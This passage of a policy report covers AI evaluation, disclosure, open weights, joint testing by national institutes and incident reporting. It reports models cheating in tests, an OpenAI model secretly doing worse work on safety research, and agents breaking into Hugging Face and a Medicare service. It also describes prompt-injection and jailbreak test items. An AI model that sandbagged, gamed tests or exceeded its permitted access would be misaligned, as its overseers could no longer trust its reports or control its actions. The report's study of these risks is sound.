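| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

No one could have compiled this table from system cards. A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, since Google's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly. Businesses can use this information to choose an agent, and regulators can use it to decide which developer to question first.

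Small differences mean much less because each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario accounts for four percentage points. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, close to Claude's result. One unusual task could therefore explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. A second tester would help only if it counted the same things, and UK AISI's rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's for that reason. In July 2026, UK AISI studied cheating in its own tests and counted actions that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to find them and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some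 cases.

### The costs of disclosure

A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. Giving the details only to evaluators reduces this danger but makes the evaluators a target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says it restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames.

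Trade secrets are harder to judge, because a company can call almost anything a secret. Anthropic's reason for its redactions has some merit on safety grounds, since a training method that spread to every rival would speed up the race. But Fudenberg and Koh's argument that secrecy undermines restraint concerns capabilities, and a developer could disclose how capable its models are, and how fast they are improving, without revealing its methods.

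A card can also run to hundreds of pages without stating what result would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the biology tests. A single sentence setting that threshold in advance would let outsiders hold the company to it, which more pages of results would not do.

Companies may suffer for disclosing problems, which is the most troubling drawback of disclosure. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had done worse work on safety research without saying so, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed the break-ins during their tests, and the European Commission is now preparing investigations of both. The Commission has good reason to ask questions, but a competitor that never looked for such behaviour, or kept quiet about it, has avoided them. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR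 warned in a preliminary note on what companies should share that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, and suggested sharing some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

Developers have less to lose when they report bad news through private channels, but they can still avoid having any to report by running fewer tests. A duty to disclose therefore works best when every developer also has a duty to test for the same dangers. Regulators could also be more lenient about problems a company reports itself than about those they discover, as competition authorities are with cartel members who confess first.

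## Shared safety research and its limits

A method that makes one AI model safer can often make others safer too. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to keep people from using it. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good. Suppose a new safety technique would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $20 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone.

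Safety research is unusual because a developer also gains when its rivals use the results. If a Chinese model escaped its operators' control, it could harm Americans, and vice versa. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to share techniques that would prevent this. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Those early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, but AI safety research is often harder to separate from the technology it is meant to control.

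### What is safe to share

Before sharing a finding, researchers can ask whether it would help someone build a more capable model and whether it would help an attacker. The answers differ between kinds of research:

| Kind of research | Example | Main danger of sharing it | Reasonable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Inspect, UK AISI's software for running tests | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability can also improve it | Everyone, apart from the most sensitive techniques and test questions |
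| Verification tools | A way to prove how much compute a training run used | A partner could build in a hidden flaw | Everyone, since open scrutiny helps to find flaws |
| Alignment methods | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | They can make models more useful and so speed up the race | Usually everyone |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | A working attack on a power grid, written by a model | Criminals could copy it | Governments and those who can fix the weakness |
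| Model weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights | Depends on what the model can do |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, so that it gives more of the kind they prefer. This makes models better at following their users' wishes, but it also makes them better products. Evaluation has the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. Testers use the instruction to find out what a model can do, and developers have built it into some reasoning models.

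A safety method that also raises capability may still be worth sharing. If rivals would reach the same capability soon anyway, withholding the method mainly leaves them with models that are harder to control.

### What rivals can work on together

Bucknall and colleagues examined what safety research rival states, chiefly the United States and China, could do together. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They assessed four research areas against these dangers and found verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

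Verification was judged well suited to cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms something that a party has already claimed. Proving how much compute a training run used, for example, does nothing to improve the model. Protocols, such as common standards for safety frameworks, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model. Joint evaluations could require a country to reveal how it protects its own networks, but rivals could more safely test whether models invent facts or produce biased answers.

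Bucknall and colleagues based this ranking only on risks and did not compare benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because neither side learns much from them, so the easiest work to agree on may also achieve the least. All 22 co-authors gave affiliations in Western countries, and Chinese researchers might rank the areas differently. They might, for instance, worry more about inspectors learning the layout of their data centres.

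In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, although the Americans still wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

### Scientific assessment across borders

Governments that disagree about policy can still commission a shared account of the evidence. Those at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain commissioned the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

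More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the panel could only comment. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, decided what to include. Specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then reviewed a combined draft. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, provided the secretariat.

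The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and governments do not have to approve its text, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The AI report can therefore be franker, but governments have less reason to feel bound by it. China nominated a member of the report's panel for both full editions. The United States took part in the 2024 interim report but withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

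Where experts disagree, the writers describe the competing views and list gaps in the evidence. For example, they report that some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government.

The 2026 edition found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The edition concluded that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it, but that they were improving in relevant areas.

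Such findings age quickly. A UN panel has since estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). In the year between two editions, complexity would therefore grow by a factor of between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8.

The UN General Assembly created that panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, no more than two from any one country. They began three-year terms on 12 February 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Their main task is to summarise the evidence on non-military AI every year without prescribing policy.

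The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven fields, including economics, human rights and child safety. This is a much broader scope than that of the International AI Safety Report, whose writers had narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

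The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish shorter briefs on urgent matters. In September it examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three factors: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

The UN panel's conclusion seems to contradict the one in the International AI Safety Report seven months earlier because the two groups define loss of control differently. The UN panel asks whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition.

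The panel has drawn criticism despite its broader membership. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the models, and expects this omission to influence policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke argues that such a panel needs scientific independence and political support, and can lose its authority if it neglects either.

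Political support is already uneven. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution that backed the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Some opponents may have objected to the wording or the sponsor, so the vote is a poor measure of what governments think of the science.

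### Agreed agendas and missing money

Scientists from rival countries have also met without their governments to agree on what needs research. Bengio and Stuart Russell, from the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, from China, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the group asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

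In Beijing in 2024, the group proposed prohibiting AI systems from certain actions, such as copying or improving themselves autonomously or deceiving their creators. Later that year in Venice, it called for international funds for safety and verification research, and said these funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares these meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

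The Singapore Conference on AI published a more detailed research agenda, the Singapore Consensus, on 8 May 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, had met the month before. They divided safety research into building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Most developers need all of this work, even though they disagree about how fast to proceed.

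Neither agenda came with a budget, and neither appears to have led to a joint American–Chinese research fund. Allies have found it easier to fund research together. In 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose original backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic, but no Chinese institution.

Agreement among these groups is also weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it may seem, because many people belong to several of them. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped start the dialogues and co-wrote Bucknall's paper. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers on the 2026 report. This overlap helps ideas pass between groups, but scientists who consider the risks exaggerated may be underrepresented.

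### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets people study and adapt a model they could not afford to train. The International AI Safety Report estimates that developing a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. With the weights, a small team can adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Outside researchers can also inspect the model's internal workings and may find flaws that its developer missed.

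A developer cannot monitor or correct downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and a skilled user can retrain a copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Attackers may also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on.

Both sides often argue about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This approach is sensible for a single decision but can mislead over a series of them. If ten releases each raised the danger by 5% over the last, each developer could truthfully say that it had added little, but the danger would have risen by 63% in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

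Developers can take a middle course by removing dangerous material from the training data and then publishing the weights. According to research cited in the International AI Safety Report, models trained this way can resist harmful retraining ten times as effectively as those with defences added after training. In October 2026 Moonshot tried this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cybersecurity material from two stages of training while keeping general programming tasks.

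Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
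| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reduced the new model's lead over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. Much of the remaining ability probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing training data may work better for subjects that ordinary users rarely need, such as how to make a virus more contagious.

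In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praises Moonshot for publishing a rare comparison of a model with and without such data, but points out that outsiders cannot check it. Moonshot justifies the release by comparison with closed models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check neglected older software.

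Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since tested the model. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June, the same month the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. Five months later, anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability.

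Moonshot's rule therefore sets no upper limit on how dangerous an open-weight model may become, because it allows an open model to follow whenever a closed one advances the frontier. The delay still has some value, because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, and its latest results suggest the gap has broadly held.

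### What rivalry does to openness

Competition between the United States and China gives both countries reasons to share less. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

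Sources disagree about how much China has gained from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying that the US government considers it the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may even explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind the American models at hacking.

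Fear of distillation can also hinder safety research. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is useful for training competing models, but it also helps outside researchers look for signs of deception. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

China proposed its own restrictions on 16 October 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and foreigners could still use Chinese models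 through websites and apps.

The exemption protects the most common form of scientific exchange, since researchers anywhere could still read and build on published Chinese work. It would do less for joint research on dangerous capabilities, which scientists often have good reason not to publish. A Chinese institute that wanted to send British colleagues an unpublished tool for measuring hacking ability might need a licence, even though sharing the tool privately would be safer than publishing it.

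## Joint testing by national institutes

Ten governments share methods for testing AI models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the members could rely on one another's tests, developers would not face ten separate rounds of testing, and a country without access to a model could still learn how dangerous it was. So far, however, their joint exercises have mainly shown that institutes can easily get different results when they run the same test on the same model.

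### How the network works

Governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of AI safety institutes there. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement suggested that members might develop evaluations together but set no specific goals. Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part in the network only through the EU, while Kenya joined the network later. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

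At that time the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it as a gathering of organisations rather than an organisation in its own right. They proposed voting rights for governments with established institutes, and a secretariat with a few permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States.

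The members chose a looser arrangement. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they made Britain the Network Coordinator, a role that involves supporting the other members and helping guide their work on shared methods, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. As far as is publicly known, the members still make decisions by agreement.

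The institutes also dropped their network's old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and made measurement their main task. Governments that disagree about regulation can accept this focus more easily, because they can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much to allow. But it also means the network does not set limits on what a model may do.

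### The joint exercises

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to learn about the process, so they used public tests that were already too easy for the best models. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first scored 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

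The institutes then compared their code and transcripts. They had set different limits on how much reasoning the model could write, and their software extracted its final answer in different ways. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A second test, SQuAD 2.0, checks whether a model invents answers to questions that a text does not answer. Here the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently:

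| Institute | Instructions | Worked examples given to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic | None | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic | Four | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | None | 82.7 |

All of these scores are correct. The American score is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British score is closer to what it does when someone simply asks. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should prefer the American approach, because a determined attacker will also refine the instructions.

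A larger exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led it jointly with Japan and Britain, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). As Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 translations in nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people fluent in the language did the same.

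Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not identify the models by score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the gap stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

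Translating the prompts raised legal and cultural problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that one copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy it there would have been harmless. Models also refused less directly in some languages, including Japanese and Farsi, in which a blunt refusal would be impolite.

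The next exercise tested AI agents, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks, which the institutes prepared in nine languages along with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, while others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or left out information the agent needed to do the job safely. An agent passed if it refused the harmful tasks and completed the harmless ones safely.

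A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail through incompetence. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which could make the tool fail.

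Britain led the other half of the testing, on hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench test and 79 from another test, Intercode. They allowed ten attempts at each task and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, probably because the unaffected model had other settings that limited the randomness.

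One model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet doubling the budget hardly helped. The more recent models that Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested on simulated attacks made better use of extra tokens. The tasks were different, but a token budget that was large enough in 2025 could now make a model look much less dangerous than it is.

The reports on the multilingual and agent exercises name nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The hacking tests did, however, use software from the US institute, CAISI. Nearly all the models in the three exercises were open-weight, so the institutes could test them without permission. The exercises let the institutes practise testing but did not give them access to the most capable models.

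Singapore and South Korea have since followed up on one weakness that the agent exercise revealed. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes agreed on the agent's design and the scoring criteria but built their test environments separately to see whether the environment changed the findings.

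### When graders disagree

Two graders can score the same answer differently. In the multilingual exercise, a user claimed to have a lock of hair from a named man at a stated address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what a laboratory would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because so much detail seemed to encourage the test.

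Suppose that a human and an AI judge each grade the same 100 answers:

| | AI judge accepts | AI judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human accepts** | 75 | 5 |
| **Human rejects** | 10 | 10 |

The human accepts 80 answers and the AI judge accepts 85, so their overall scores differ by only five points. But they disagree about 15 answers, and the AI judge accepts half of the answers that the human considers unsafe. If a government required 82% of answers to be acceptable, the model would pass only if the AI judge graded it.

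Agreement on 85 answers is also less impressive than it sounds. If both had accepted answers at random, at the same overall rates, they would be expected to agree on

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71,

or 71 answers out of 100.

The disagreement in this example is realistic. In the multilingual exercise, the AI judge and the human graders disagreed on 15.0% of answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for one AI judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so testers cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. Human graders are not entirely reliable either, since some in the multilingual exercise changed their minds when they read the same prompt again.

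Institutes can also agree on every grade and still report very different scores, because they may count attempts differently. In the agent exercise, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. Take a task that a model solves in 30% of attempts. An institute that reports the average will give it 30%. An institute that asks whether the model can solve the task at least once in ten independent attempts will find that it does so with a probability of

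1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The first figure matters more to a business that needs an agent to work every time, and the second to an attacker who can keep trying.

### Relying on another country's test

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators and addresses many of these problems. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define what a test should find out, choose suitable benchmarks and make results comparable by attending to model settings and scoring. It also covers how to draw out a model's abilities and keep logs that help testers find errors. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

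To accept another country's result in place of its own test, a country would need more than common guidance. Both countries would have to know that the test used the model version the developer intended to release, and whether its safeguards were on. They would need to agree on the tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rules. The country accepting the result would also need the transcripts, or the right to repeat part of the test. Without either, it could not find a mistake like the one that lowered Singapore's result by six points in the pilot.

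Sharing that evidence is difficult. Adan and colleagues point out that developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared more widely. Governments may also refuse to share results that affect national security. Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or hacking. This protects the public, but a foreign government would have to take the most important results on trust. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing such work only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence.

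Chemical regulators have solved a similar problem. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed test methods and quality rules. National inspectors check compliance, and each government decides whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could likewise separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Their job would be harder, though, because developers update their models often and a model, unlike a chemical, may detect that it is being tested.

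### Foreign access to American models

The closest partnership in the network is between Britain and the United States, whose institutes signed an agreement to work together in April 2024, before the network existed. They jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available to the public, within a week of its launch. But UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to unreleased American models and depends on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

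In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

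On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later Conner still listed foreign access among the open questions about the unpublished framework for testing American models. The withdrawal suggests that the framework does not forbid developers from sharing unreleased models with Britain. Anthropic's system card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, published in November, includes tests by UK AISI, which is further evidence that access has resumed.

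The framework could still delay British testing. If the White House counts UK AISI among the "trusted partners" of Executive Order 14409, a developer that follows the framework would have to make UK AISI wait until the American tests were over. If those tests took the full 30 days and the developer released the model on day 35, UK AISI would have five days to test it before release.

The American argument for going first has some merit. A model that is very good at finding security flaws is dangerous to share before those flaws are fixed, and every additional recipient is another target for thieves. But British banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so Britain also needs time to prepare. Two institutes are also more likely than one to find a flaw in a model's safeguards.

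Regardless of the framework's terms, the American government can stop developers from sharing models by other means, as it did in June with its export controls on Anthropic's models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) describes how this strengthened other countries' desire for AI that they control. The network's other members have even less assurance of access than Britain. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, opened UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This will be of limited use for unreleased models unless the developers, and in practice the American government, agree to share them.

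### China outside the network

China is the most important country missing from the network, because its developers are closer to the frontier than those of any other non-member. Members can test Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's help, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. But they cannot examine models that Chinese companies are still developing, and may learn about a dangerous one only shortly before it becomes impossible to recall. Singapore and Australia ran even the Mandarin tests in the multilingual exercise without a Chinese institute.

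Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2024 under which governments with established institutes would be core members with full voting rights. Particular Chinese scientists, university centres or research organisations could become associates or observers. Observers could join specific working groups and use selected resources but would not take part in decisions. Members could add or remove associates and observers without first settling their relations with the Chinese government.

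As observers, Chinese researchers could help the network write guidance on settings, scoring and translation, which is largely public anyway. Members would be far more reluctant to share hacking tests or elicitation techniques. Bucknall and colleagues similarly rank cooperation on common protocols as safer for rivals than cooperation on evaluations.

The proposal is less clear about why China would accept a lower rank than Kenya or Singapore. University researchers might value the contact, but they could not promise access to a company's unreleased models or commit their government. A separate arrangement between the American and Chinese institutes might therefore achieve more on dangerous capabilities, and observers could help keep the two countries' methods compatible.

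### Cooperation without the power to stop a release

The institutes can still influence a model even though they cannot block it. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and developers have their own reasons to fix them. The joint exercises may make such tests more accurate. But there is little sign that the exercises themselves have affected any release. They used models that were already available, and the reports on two of the three concealed which model produced which result, so neither customers nor regulators could act on the results.

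This anonymity probably made it easier for governments to admit their mistakes to one another. Singapore could correct its pilot score without a developer complaining that the first score had cost it sales. If a bad result could block a release, developers would challenge the settings and translations, and their governments might support them.

The EU's AI Office, a member of the network, already faces this problem. It helped run the hacking tests in 2025, and the Commission can now order a frontier model off the European market. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the AI Office might draw on the network's work for its rules. If it did, methods that ten governments developed voluntarily could become the basis for a binding decision in Europe. The United States would then have a stronger reason to take part in the exercises, and perhaps also to resist their conclusions.

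## Incident reporting and the US–China warning channel

Tests before release miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear quickly when a model causes harm or escapes its developer's control. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and it usually depends on companies to tell it about incidents.

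### From detection to response

An incident report starts with someone noticing a problem. The developer may do so if the model runs on its own servers, but not if someone has downloaded a copy. A victim may see an intruder in its network without knowing that the intruder is an AI agent, or whose. Ordinary breach laws place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data are affected. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives it 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. AI laws place the duty on the developer, which must first decide whether the event qualifies:

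| | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
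| **California, SB 53** | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

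The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines for that report come from the voluntary Code, which also calls for signatories to provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and hurt nobody, a signatory of the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. In California, the developer would usually not have to report it. New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to an event outside the state's definition.

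Unlike the AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services can't order the developer to fix anything, though it can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. None of these laws requires the recipient to warn a foreign government, and no federal law requires American developers to report AI incidents to Washington.

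### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, several AI models accessed real-world systems without permission during training or testing. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in in July involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, which led to the company's eleven-day pause.

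Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies. All three had disclosed break-ins by August, so the one at Hugging Face became public within weeks. The Australian case may have taken longer to become public. OpenAI's account was available by 17 November, about five months after the event, though the company may have published it earlier.

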